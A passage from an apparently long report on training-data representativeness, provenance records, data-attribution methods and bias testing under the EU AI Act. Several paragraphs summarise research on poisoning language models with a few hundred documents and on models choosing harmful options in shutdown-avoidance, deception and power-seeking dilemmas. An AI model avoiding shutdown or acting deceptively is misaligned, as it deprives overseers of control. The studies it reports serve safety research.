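| Gini coefficient for creators' countries | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Data from North American and European creators | 93% | 61% | 60% |
| Data from African and South American creators | under 0.2% | under 0.2% | under 0.2% |
| Data whose own licence bars commercial use | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Data with such a limit in one of its sources | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

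The number of countries and languages in the datasets rose every year, but geographic concentration has not changed significantly since 2013. For languages, only the spread of text across language families improved. These figures are weaker evidence of who is represented than they seem. A dataset written entirely by people living in Kenya counts as American if the organisation that released it has its headquarters in the United States. The text figures also cover only post-training datasets.

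The last two rows of the table show what happens when people repackage data. Someone collects text under certain terms, someone else adds it to a larger collection, and the new licence omits the old conditions. Information about the people who wrote the text can disappear in the same way.

### Records that software can read

Hand tracing is too slow for datasets that change every month, so several groups have defined records that software can read. The most general is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. It describes entities (such as a file), activities (such as a filtering run) and agents (whoever was responsible), and links them with relations such as "was derived from". According to *NovaFabric* (2026), OpenLineage similarly records the jobs, runs and datasets in data pipelines.

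In 2024 the industry consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets. A Croissant file lists a dataset's name, licence, creators and files, and describes the fields in each record so that training software can load the data directly. An optional extension has fields for known biases and limitations. Hugging Face generates Croissant files automatically for many of its datasets. This makes the format common but does not improve the information, so if the uploader left the licence blank, it is blank in the Croissant file too.

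The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies from several industries, published its Data Provenance Standards in the same year. They include fields for where the data came from, when it was generated, and its intended use. These fields are closer to Article 10(2) than anything in the EU's public summary. They suit a hospital's discharge letters or a bank's transaction records, where a company can fill them in once for the whole dataset, but for a web crawl the accurate geography entry is "worldwide".

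*OpenDataArena* (2025) tries to reconstruct the lineage of datasets automatically and retrospectively. It represents datasets as points in a graph, with an arrow wherever one inherits from another, and works backwards from recent datasets to their ancestors. It covers only datasets hosted on Hugging Face since 2020, and can trace a chain only as far as somebody has documented it.

### Crawled pages and synthetic text

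The main obstacle to recording the lineage of a crawl is that a page's address seldom identifies the writer or shows whether the site copied the text from another. When a developer removes duplicates, the one copy kept may be from a site that copied the text, and the recorded address will be that site's. Storage is a smaller obstacle. At 200 bytes per page for the address, date and filter results, the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive would need about 430 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold.

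Large companies track lineage at this scale, but only coarsely. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) describes a system at Meta that follows data through graphs with billions of points. The system records which process produced a table but deliberately does not track completeness below the level of the dataset. An auditor could use such a system to learn that a corpus had passed through a language filter, but not how many Welsh pages the filter had wrongly discarded.

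Synthetic text leaves a different gap in the record, at the model that generated it. In the 2024 audit, Longpre and colleagues found that the amount of synthetic text rose from less than 0.1 per cent of the amount of text from web encyclopedias in 2020 to 10 per cent in 2024. Four of the five models that dataset makers used most often were OpenAI's. The makers of 15 per cent of the synthetic datasets named the generator only as "ChatGPT", with no version. Even when the version is known, the model's training data are secret. If a developer asks such a model for 100,000 questions and answers in Welsh, the lineage record can show the instructions, the model and the date, but nobody outside the company can say which Welsh writers, if any, the model learned from.

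A developer who asks a model to rewrite existing documents can store a link from each new text to its original. The link records where the content came from, though the phrasing still comes from the model.

### Word-for-word matches

Attribution tools need access to the training corpus. Text that a model has reproduced exactly is the easiest to search for, and infini-gram, a search engine for such corpora, finds it quickly. The program lists every position in the corpus and sorts the positions by the text that follows them, much as a dictionary sorts words. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches. Searching a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 42 halvings.

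Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tracing tool on infini-gram for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data. The tool searches everything the model was trained on, 3.2 billion documents in all, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that also occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
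2. It multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, which gives long and unusual stretches the lowest scores, and keeps the lowest-scoring ones. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search score, by how well they fit the user's question and the whole answer.

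Users can then read the documents, often with a link to the original page. In 98 test conversations, GPT-4o rated 63 per cent of the top-ranked documents and 55 per cent of the top five as relevant. A match does not show that the model learned the phrase from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

Exact matching misses paraphrases, translations and even small edits. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which some names had been replaced. The tool did well on fragments of seven tokens, but in longer passages each new name cut the match short, and it ranked the true source first far less often than a competing method.

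### Influence functions

Influence functions do not depend on wording. They estimate how a model's output would change if a training example were removed, without training the model again. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive them by giving one example *z* a little extra weight in training and calculating how the best parameters shift. Removing the example is the same calculation with a negative weight of 1/*N*, which gives

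change in *f* ≈ (1/*N*) · ∇*f*(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ*)

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and θ* is the list of the trained model's parameters. *L*(*z*, θ*) is the loss on the training example *z*, meaning how badly the model predicts it. *f* is whatever the researcher wants to explain, usually the loss on a particular answer. ∇ is the gradient, a list showing how much a small change in each parameter would raise the quantity that follows, and the raised T means that the two lists are multiplied together. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average training loss curves as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. If *f* is the loss on an answer and the result is positive, removing the example would make the answer less likely, so the example supported it.

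The simplest "model" is an average. Take 100 measurements with a mean of 10, and remove one whose value is 20. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for the removed measurement is 10 − 20 = −10, so the formula predicts the mean will change by −0.1. The true change is −0.101.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it. GradSim, the crudest method, ignores H and only checks whether two examples push the parameters in similar directions. K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of H with a combination of two much smaller tables. Grosse and colleagues used a refined version, EK-FAC, on models with up to 52 billion parameters, but could search only a fraction of the training text.

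Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a whole corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient of each example to 65,536 numbers and stores it for later queries. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on C4's 365 million passages, the index took up 87 terabytes. Recent corpora contain about a hundred times as many tokens.

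The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimated only the effect of nudging the finished model towards an example while keeping it close to its current state. This can differ from the effect of training without the example from the start.

### How well influence estimates hold up

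Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 factual questions. They trained the model for one further step on each passage the method ranked highly and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The average gain was 2.11 percentage points, against 0.83 for passages that BM25 had found. But BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, with at least one in its top ten for 84.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. Many influential passages only mentioned one of the names involved or strengthened a general expectation, such as that a person's language is probably English. In larger models, influential passages were more likely to state the fact.

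A stricter test is to remove data and retrain. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the questions that only the fully trained model got right, then checked how many of the ten sentences ranked highest by influence functions came from the removed set. In the model trained on the most text, the share reached 86 per cent for phrases like "there are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself" it was at most 30 per cent, although influence functions did better in models trained on less text, and a keyword search found the reflexives every time. For facts the share was at most 35 per cent.

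Most of the other highly ranked sentences had some connection to the question. For instance, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, K-FAC mostly returned sentences that named only one of the two things in the question. The models had at most 5.6 billion tokens of training text, and the researchers ran each experiment once, so the percentages may not carry over to large models.

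Removing the documents that influence functions rank as most responsible for a problem does not always fix it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, describe an attempt to make a model less toxic. Deleting the 10 per cent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxic output by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half of all the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Targeting individual tokens worked far better, cutting toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effect of removing or reweighting data.

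*Bergson* (2026) presents an open-source library with the first public version of MAGIC, a more exact method that calculates the effect of each training example by working backwards through the entire training run. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison because it does not scale well to many questions.

### A wrong answer about Welsh housing law

Suppose a housing charity in Wales asks a model, in Welsh, how much notice a landlord must give to end a rolling tenancy without a reason, and the model answers two months. That was the rule until the Renting Homes (Wales) Act 2016 took effect in December 2022, and the period is now usually six months. England kept a two-month rule until May 2026, and the web has far more text about English tenancies than about Welsh ones.

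If the developer saved each page's address and crawl date, lineage records could show how many pages in the corpus were in Welsh, how many came from the official legislation site, and how many the crawler fetched after December 2022. If it fetched none after that date, the model could not have learned how the new rule worked in practice, and the charity has a likely explanation. For a model trained on Common Corpus, anyone could do part of this by filtering on language and collection. Langlais and colleagues give the source address for the vast majority of its documents.

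OLMoTrace might match the Welsh phrase for "two months' notice" to an advice page from 2015, and the charity would then see that the rule was out of date. It might equally match the phrase to an employment contract, or find no match if the model had in effect translated an English page. The charity could also search an infini-gram index for the name of the 2016 Act in both languages. Finding no matches would be good evidence that the corpus never names the Act, but finding 500 would not show that any of the documents explain notice periods.

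Influence functions could point to English-language pages behind the Welsh answer, since Grosse and colleagues found that larger models carry over what they learn from one language to another. Those pages might well be right about England. When Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers, they found passages supporting the answer in 28.5 per cent of cases, often because it was correct for something else. One model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the test expected Australia, and both countries have a Victoria Park. Partial matches were more common, which suggests the model was guessing. But influence functions rank whatever they search, so some page always ranks first, even if the corpus contains nothing about Welsh tenancies.

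### Measuring what is missing

Infini-gram can confirm that a phrase is absent from the training data, but only if someone thinks to search for it. Influence functions can estimate the effect of a missing document, because the formula works for adding an example as well as removing one. The charity could supply a Welsh guide to the 2016 Act, and the developer could estimate how training on it would change the answer. The estimate would be less reliable for 10,000 new documents because, as Matlin and colleagues point out, the effect of a group is not the sum of its members' scores. They also warn that the data that most shaped a model in the past may not be the most useful data to add next.

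Developers could record gaps in their training data as they create them. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which concerns drug research, proposes "exclusion provenance", an account of why some observations were never made or are unavailable. For a web corpus, developers could count, by language and domain, the pages that each filter removed and the sites that refused the crawler. Researchers were able to work out some of this afterwards for C4 because it was published in three versions. These counts would still omit anything that people never put online.

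Maps of a corpus are another possibility, but they are easy to misread. Langlais and colleagues mapped the languages in Common Corpus across the world, placing each at one city and leaving out those with fewer than 10,000 documents, so a blank region could mean 9,000 documents or none.

Combining such a map with outside statistics can show how well datasets represent each country. For each country, Mahari and colleagues multiplied the share of the population who speak each language by the number of datasets that contain it, then added up the results. English-speaking and Western European countries scored highest. However, a minority language hardly affects the score. In the 2021 census, about 18 per cent of people in Wales said they could speak Welsh, and nearly everyone there speaks English. If 1,000 datasets contained English and five contained Welsh, Wales would score about 991, of which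 Welsh would contribute 0.9. The score also gives small and large datasets equal weight.

A developer could instead compare a language's share of the tokens with its speakers' share of a population. Suppose Welsh makes up 0.01 per cent of a corpus. The census counted about 538,000 Welsh speakers, which is 0.0066 per cent of the world's population, so by that standard the corpus has one and a half times as much Welsh as it should. The same speakers are about 0.8 per cent of the UK population, and by that standard the corpus has one eightieth as much Welsh as it should. Neither comparison shows whether the corpus covers housing law.

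A catalogue of existing works is more useful than a census for finding what a corpus is missing. The official legislation site lists every Act of the Welsh parliament in both English and Welsh, so a developer could check which Acts are in the corpus and in what version. Bandy and Vincent similarly compared BookCorpus with the books on Smashwords. The method works wherever somebody keeps a good list, as governments do for laws and national libraries do for books, but forum posts and family blogs have no such list.

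An outsider can make these comparisons only for an open corpus. The developer of a closed corpus could publish the counts or let an auditor run the searches on the developer's machines. *Beyond survivorship bias* suggests the second arrangement for confidential drug data. The comparisons work for languages but not for age groups, because readers can rarely recognise an age group from the text.

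## Adding representative data after pretraining

The Portuguese retailer can count the age groups in its own applications, which nobody can do for a web corpus. One proposal is therefore to apply the requirement to the data a firm adds once it knows how the model will be used. The firm can fine-tune the model, train it on people's choices between answers, or supply documents for it to retrieve from during use, and "representative" means something different in each case.

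### Whom the added data can represent

With fine-tuning, the test in Article 10 works much as it did for the retailer's own classifier, with future applicants as the target population. Developers of general assistants also fine-tune their models, using example requests paired with good answers, which is known as instruction tuning. Their target population is the requests people will make, which is much harder to list. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026), a review, reports that human judges preferred the answers of a model tuned this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

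Preference data record which of two answers a human judge liked better. Some developers train a second model to predict these choices and use its scores to adjust the language model, while others train the language model directly on the pairs. Either way, the dataset is a sample of both requests and judges. It might include requests from every region of Portugal but only the opinions of forty contractors in Lisbon. For a hiring assistant, the judges could be recruiters, applicants or members of the public, groups that would probably disagree about how to treat a five-year gap in a CV.

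A panel of judges that matches the population does not guarantee that the model's answers will reflect the population's preferences. Suppose 80 per cent of the judges prefer answer A and 20 per cent prefer B. The usual method scores the answers so that the gap between them is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 in favour of A. A model trained only to get high scores would then give A every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can change the model, so it may still sometimes give B, but only if it did so before the training.

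Preference data may also have little effect. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that the fine-tuning data established a model's values and that widely used preference datasets hardly changed them afterwards. Synthetic pairs could change them if the researchers made the two answers differ more in the values they expressed. A representative panel would therefore achieve little if it had to choose between answers that expressed much the same values.

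Retrieval adds data without changing the model's parameters. When a request arrives, a search program looks for relevant passages in a collection and adds them to the prompt. The retailer could build a collection that covers every foreign diploma its applicants are likely to hold. But the model receives only the passages that the search returns, and Guruprakash and Krithika warn that it will faithfully quote a wrong passage. If the search found the right entry for 95 per cent of Portuguese diplomas but only 60 per cent of Ukrainian ones, applicants with Ukrainian diplomas would be worse off even though the collection was complete.

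Retrieval works better for facts, such as the notice period in Wales, than for judgements, such as whether years in a family shop count as retail experience. Article 10 is also a poor fit for retrieval, because retrieved documents are not training, validation or testing data.

### A trillion tokens and 50,000 applications

If the retailer's 50,000 applications were added to a corpus of one trillion tokens, they would make up 0.005 per cent of the combined data. If 1 per cent of the corpus were in Portuguese, the applications would increase the amount of Portuguese by half a per cent.

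But a model does not average its data. It processes them in order, and each batch adjusts the parameters that earlier batches produced. A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the model holds one estimate, such as how much a school certificate matters for shop work, and each fine-tuning example moves it one ten-thousandth of the way towards that example's value. After *n* examples, the share of the estimate that still comes from pretraining is

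(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/10,000)

For 50,000 examples this is e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent, so data that make up 0.005 per cent of the tokens now determine more than 99 per cent of the estimate.

If the model keeps a separate estimate for applicants over 55, who supply 1,000 of the examples, the share of that estimate left from pretraining is e^(−0.1), or 90 per cent. Reducing that share to 1 per cent would take about 46,000 applications from people over 55. The same dataset almost completely replaces what the model had learned about younger applicants but hardly changes what it had learned about older ones. Real models share much of what they learn between groups, so the difference will usually be smaller.

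Experiments also show that the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its influence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They varied the text about AI systems, adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to some of the corpora, and then measured how often each model chose the harmful option in invented dilemmas, such as ones about avoiding shutdown. After identical post-training (the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a raw model into an assistant), a model that had seen the synthetic documents throughout pretraining chose the harmful option 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for a model that had seen about a tenth as many, all at the very end of pretraining.

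The number of documents can also matter more than their share of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 malicious documents compromised models to a similar degree whether the corpus had 6 billion or 260 billion tokens.

### Early experiments on inherited bias

The first experiments on whether fine-tuning data override pretraining data suggested that they do. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to recognise people's occupations from online biographies and, separately, to flag toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they reduced the model's pretrained bias, added random noise to its parameters, or left out pretraining. The bias of the finished classifiers hardly changed. However strongly the researchers reduced the pretrained bias, the model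 was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

The fine-tuning data explained far more of the bias than the pretrained model did. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10 per cent higher, the model's success rate on "she" biographies, relative to "he" biographies, was 6.5 per cent higher. A large cut in the pretrained bias changed that ratio by only 0.5 per cent.

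Steed and colleagues tried to reduce bias by balancing the fine-tuning data, removing biographies with the more common pronoun in each occupation. The pattern of bias was almost identical with and without balancing, with a correlation of 0.94. Balancing left the wording of the remaining biographies unchanged. Equal numbers of each pronoun could therefore satisfy a statistical test of representativeness without making the classifier fairer.

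Balancing worked better for images. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, fine-tuned a pretrained image model on 1,024 photographs of celebrities to detect bags under the eyes. Women made up 20 per cent of the people with bags. The model wrongly detected bags on men 46 percentage points more often than on women. When the researchers raised women's share of this group in the training images to 30 per cent, the gap fell to 27 points with no loss of accuracy. At 40 per cent, it fell to 5 points with a small loss of accuracy.

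They also fine-tuned models on 128 photographs of household objects and tested them on Dollar Street, a collection from homes around the world. When a tenth of the fine-tuning images came from Dollar Street, a model pretrained on mostly Western pictures got 8.4 per cent right, and one pretrained on a more diverse collection got 13.1 per cent. Doubling that share, which took about 13 more Dollar Street images, raised the first model to 21.7 per cent, a larger gain than the one from more diverse pretraining.

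The best training sets in these experiments were designed to differ from the target population, as were the best mixtures of documents in the tax office example. They also had to be large enough to overcome the pretrained bias, which stopped mattering after about 512 images for earrings but only after about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Bags under the eyes are less conspicuous and more closely tied to gender in the data.

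### Newer evidence from language models

Both early studies tested models with a fixed list of possible answers. Newer studies of models that generate text have found that more of the tendencies from pretraining remain.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is. They compared two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each tuned on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias patterns than models with the same instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by others showed the same pattern. However, OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from the pretraining corpus.

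Before tuning, OLMo and T5 scored close to zero for bias towards believable conclusions, on a scale from −1 to 1. After tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Tuning brought out the bias, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction, since most of the swapped models kept the direction of the pretrained model they came from.

This helps explain an apparently opposite result. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that most pretrained models rarely give in to cues such as a user's stated opinion, and that the tendency to do so comes largely from alignment tuning. A firm that inspected only the pretraining corpus would miss it.

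Instruction tuning left the pattern of gender bias across occupations almost unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they measured the difference between how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. Instruction tuning reduced the average difference from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral 7B and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon 40B. The correlation between the biases of the tuned and untuned versions across occupations was at least 0.98.

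The experiments on text about AI, described above, also found differences that lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on extra stories about well-behaved AI chose the harmful option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model pretrained on ordinary web text. Both had the same post-training, about 4 billion tokens of conversations followed by 270,000 preference pairs. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in this data were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas their test covered deception and power-seeking. Post-training that covered the tested situations might have narrowed the gap.

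These results suggest that later data replace earlier tendencies mainly in the situations the later data cover. Steed's classifiers were trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of the task they were tested on. A typical instruction dataset has few, if any, examples in which a model must decide who a pronoun refers to.

### Tendencies that return

A tendency that fine-tuning has suppressed can also come back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe answers began with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. But the unsafe answers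 directly opposed the earlier fine-tuning, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the effects of harmless updates.

Ji and colleagues also offer a theory that treats the model as a compressor of all its training data. Under simplifying assumptions, when a little new data arrives, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. For the retailer, the fit to its applications would worsen on the order of 20,000 times as fast as the fit to the trillion-token corpus. If the theory is right, a dataset's relative size affects how well the effect of fine-tuning survives the next update more than how strong that effect is at first. A company that fine-tunes on fair data in January and on product descriptions in June would have to check for bias again after the second round.

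*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) presents a method that greatly reduced stereotyped answers, but much more bias remained on questions with no clear answer than on others. Ranking two similar CVs is often such a question. The paper also reports that some fine-tuning methods work well on particular datasets or categories of bias and poorly on others.

### Suitable data in the wrong place

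Fine-tuning data can accurately represent one use and still cause harm in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on sets of about 1,000 questions and answers. The answers were appropriate in their setting, such as advice on choosing farm animals by sex. They then asked the models questions from a setting where the same behaviour would be wrong. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of harmful answers among the four models.

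| Appropriate behaviour in the training data | Subject of the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping or sharing research data | Privacy of personal data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing risky acts by animals or soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

General safety tests showed almost no change, so a firm that ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding good examples from the affected subject did, as did putting such examples in the prompt. Bakman and colleagues designed the test questions to resemble the training questions, which probably made the effect larger, but the effect persisted when they reworded the questions.

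A firm that makes software for livestock breeders could therefore fine-tune a model on a flawless sample of questions about breeding and make it worse at advising those breeders on hiring farmhands. To prevent this, the firm would have to know in advance which other subjects its customers would raise, which is again the problem of listing a model's uses.

Adding data can also damage abilities the model already had. Osváth and colleagues found that Racka-4B, the Hungarian version of Qwen3-4B, scored on average almost 16 points lower than the original on five tests translated into Hungarian when step-by-step reasoning was switched on. On a test of open-ended requests in Hungarian, its score fell from 59.9 to 13.9. Another Hungarian model, PULI Trio-Q, beat the model it was built from on four of the five translated tests, so the damage is avoidable. One likely reason for Racka's losses is that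 training on raw text rewards correct spelling but does not reinforce what the original model learned in post-training, such as following instructions.

### When representative fine-tuning data is enough

The case for regulating only the fine-tuning data is strongest for systems with narrow outputs. If the retailer fine-tunes a model to produce a single score for each application, its 50,000 examples cover the task directly, and it can test the system on applications it has set aside. The contents of the pretraining corpus then matter much less. The retailer still needs good labels, as it did for its own classifier, and equal numbers of examples from each group may not remove a bias in the wording.

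The argument is much weaker for rare groups, even when the output is narrow. The retailer would have to set aside some of its 1,000 applications from people over 55 for testing. Repeating the others many times during training would, in the toy calculation, replace more of the pretrained estimate, but the model might memorise a few hundred careers instead of learning what makes an older applicant suitable. If older applicants' CVs look much like everyone else's, the model may do well without the repetition, as the chest X-ray model did for older patients.

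An open-ended assistant has no single task for its fine-tuning data to represent. Its developers can add instruction data for more kinds of request, which helps with those requests. On other requests, its behaviour depends on its pretraining and on habits carried over from training on other subjects. A rule that covered only the data added after pretraining would leave out much of what determines the assistant's answers.

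A firm that only writes prompts has no fine-tuning data to make representative, but it can include examples in the prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues tested the effect of balanced examples by giving Llama 3 8B up to 100 of them. With 100 examples balanced between stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and unclear cases, the average gender difference fell from 27.8 to 18.3 points, but accuracy also fell, from 94.9 to 83.1 per cent. The occupations that had leaned male or female mostly still did, and the remaining biases had a correlation of 0.91 with the model's original ones.

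A more elaborate prompting method cut the difference in Llama 3 8B to 5.7 points, but the original pattern remained strong in the three other models the researchers tried it on. Prompting can reduce the difference even when the correlation stays high. In Llama 3 70B, simply asking the question as a multiple-choice instruction cut the average difference from 22.0 to 9.9 points, and the correlation was still 0.94. The researchers suspect that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts, so current models, which are far stronger, may do better.

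Adding documents would give the firm writing the prompts more control over facts, but no way to correct how the model assesses people. If the retailer relies on prompts alone, it can choose a different supplier, restrict what the system does or refuse to use it for some applicants, but it cannot correct the training data. A requirement that covers only data added later would not apply to the supplier's training data either.

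## Testing the finished model instead of its data

A retailer that only writes prompts for another company's model cannot change the training data, but it can run applications through the finished system and count the mistakes. The argument for judging a system this way is that if it ranks older applicants as accurately as younger ones, they are not harmed by a shortage of texts by people their age in the training data. Alloula and colleagues' chest X-ray model and Longpre and colleagues' model trained without academic papers, both described earlier, support this argument. Testing would have found nothing wrong with either model, although an inspector who counted records would have faulted both.

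Testing is also possible when the supplier keeps its training data secret. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the checks the Act calls for into controls, such as documentation, and tests, which measure behaviour. Either kind can apply to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. A datasheet is a control on data, while running CVs through the retailer's system is a test of the final product. The paper treats the two kinds as complementary, because controls establish accountability and tests provide evidence of what the system does. The proposal to judge outputs instead of data goes further, because it would replace the control with the test.

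### Five choices before a test

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately for each group instead of as one average. Before starting, the tester has to choose a use, the groups to compare, the test inputs, a metric and the largest acceptable gap between groups.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited fourteen language models with a method economists use to test employers, in which pairs of applications differ only in the applicant's name. The table compares the choices they made in the audit with those the Portuguese retailer might make.

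| Choice | The retailer | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Ranking applications for shop and office jobs in Portugal | Deciding whom to call back for entry-level jobs in the United States |
| Groups | Applicants over 55 and younger applicants | Applicants with distinctively Black or White names |
| Inputs | Real past applications | 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for about 6,000 real job postings |
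| Metric | Share of suitable applicants placed near the top | Share of applicants who get a "yes" |
| Tolerated gap | Perhaps 5 points | None stated; the test is whether the gap differs from zero |

In a paired test, only pairs that get two different answers provide evidence of a difference. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, which checks whether a split this uneven could be chance, gives (953 − 443 − 1)²/(953 + 443), or about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

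The right metric depends on the inputs. The invented applicants in a pair have the same qualifications, so any gap in acceptance is unjustified, and the retailer doesn't need to know who was suitable. Real older and younger applicants may differ in suitability, so the retailer needs a trustworthy judgement of each one, which raises the problem of biased labels again.

A statistical test cannot determine how large a gap to tolerate. With so many pairs, a gap of 0.40 points for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was significant at the 5 per cent level, but someone has to decide whether 0.4 points matters. The tester also needs a minimum standard, because a system that misjudges a third of every group has no gap between groups.

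### The purpose problem in the test set

The retailer can easily choose a use to test for, but this is hard for the developer of a general assistant. In the earlier example, the model whose corpus matched the tax office has an average error of 1.20 per cent on a test set that represents the tax office's users and 3.78 per cent on one that represents the clinics' users. Both results are correct, but neither is the model's general error rate.

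Disaggregated results help here because they can be recombined. If the developer publishes separate error rates for the standard language and the dialect, the clinics can weight each rate by that group's share of their patients and get an overall error rate of 3.78 per cent without running a test. A corpus allows no calculation this simple. But the clinics' calculation works only for groups the developer measured, and only if dialect speakers' questions about tax are as hard for the model as their questions about medicine.

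The legal standard is the same, because even a firm that is responsible only for its testing data must ensure that data is "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose.

### How COMPL-AI measured Article 10

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to turn the AI Act into measurements for language models. They translated each legal requirement into a technical one, matched it to existing benchmarks where they could, and ran the suite on twelve models, nine open and three closed. They stress that the framework is not an official compliance tool.

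For Article 10, they reasoned that a pretraining corpus is meant to cover all human text, so they concentrated on how it treats sensitive groups. One check runs a toxicity classifier over every sentence in the corpus and averages the scores. The other finds words that refer to groups, such as "black" or "female", and measures whether the surrounding text is positive or negative. Like the Chinese limits on forbidden content, neither check compares the corpus with a population.

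Guldimann and colleagues could not run even these checks because the models' training data were inaccessible, so they left the checks out of the results. All twelve models still scored 0.99 or 1.00 under the heading "Privacy and Data Governance". Those scores came from tests for memorised passages of copyrighted books and memorised personal information. Every model got full marks on personal information, which the researchers attribute to benchmarks too weak to detect memorisation. A buyer who read only the heading and the scores could conclude that all twelve developers had managed their data almost perfectly.

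The suite also tests outputs for bias, which is the nearest substitute for testing the data. Guldimann and colleagues argue that these tests are necessary anyway, because the effect of biased data on a model may not be visible in the data. One benchmark, BBQ, describes ambiguous situations and counts prejudiced answers. Another measures whether a model's judgement of people's income depends on their sex. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.68 out of 1 for diversity and fairness, a category that combines five such benchmarks. The researchers tested each model without the prompts, documents and screens of a real product, so the scores do not relate to any intended purpose.

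### Do general bias benchmarks predict bias in use?

A buyer could still use such scores to choose the less biased of two models if bias on benchmarks correlated with bias in actual use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) tested this for stereotypes about gender and occupation by comparing benchmark-style tests with RUTEd ("Realistic Use and Tangible Effects") evaluations.

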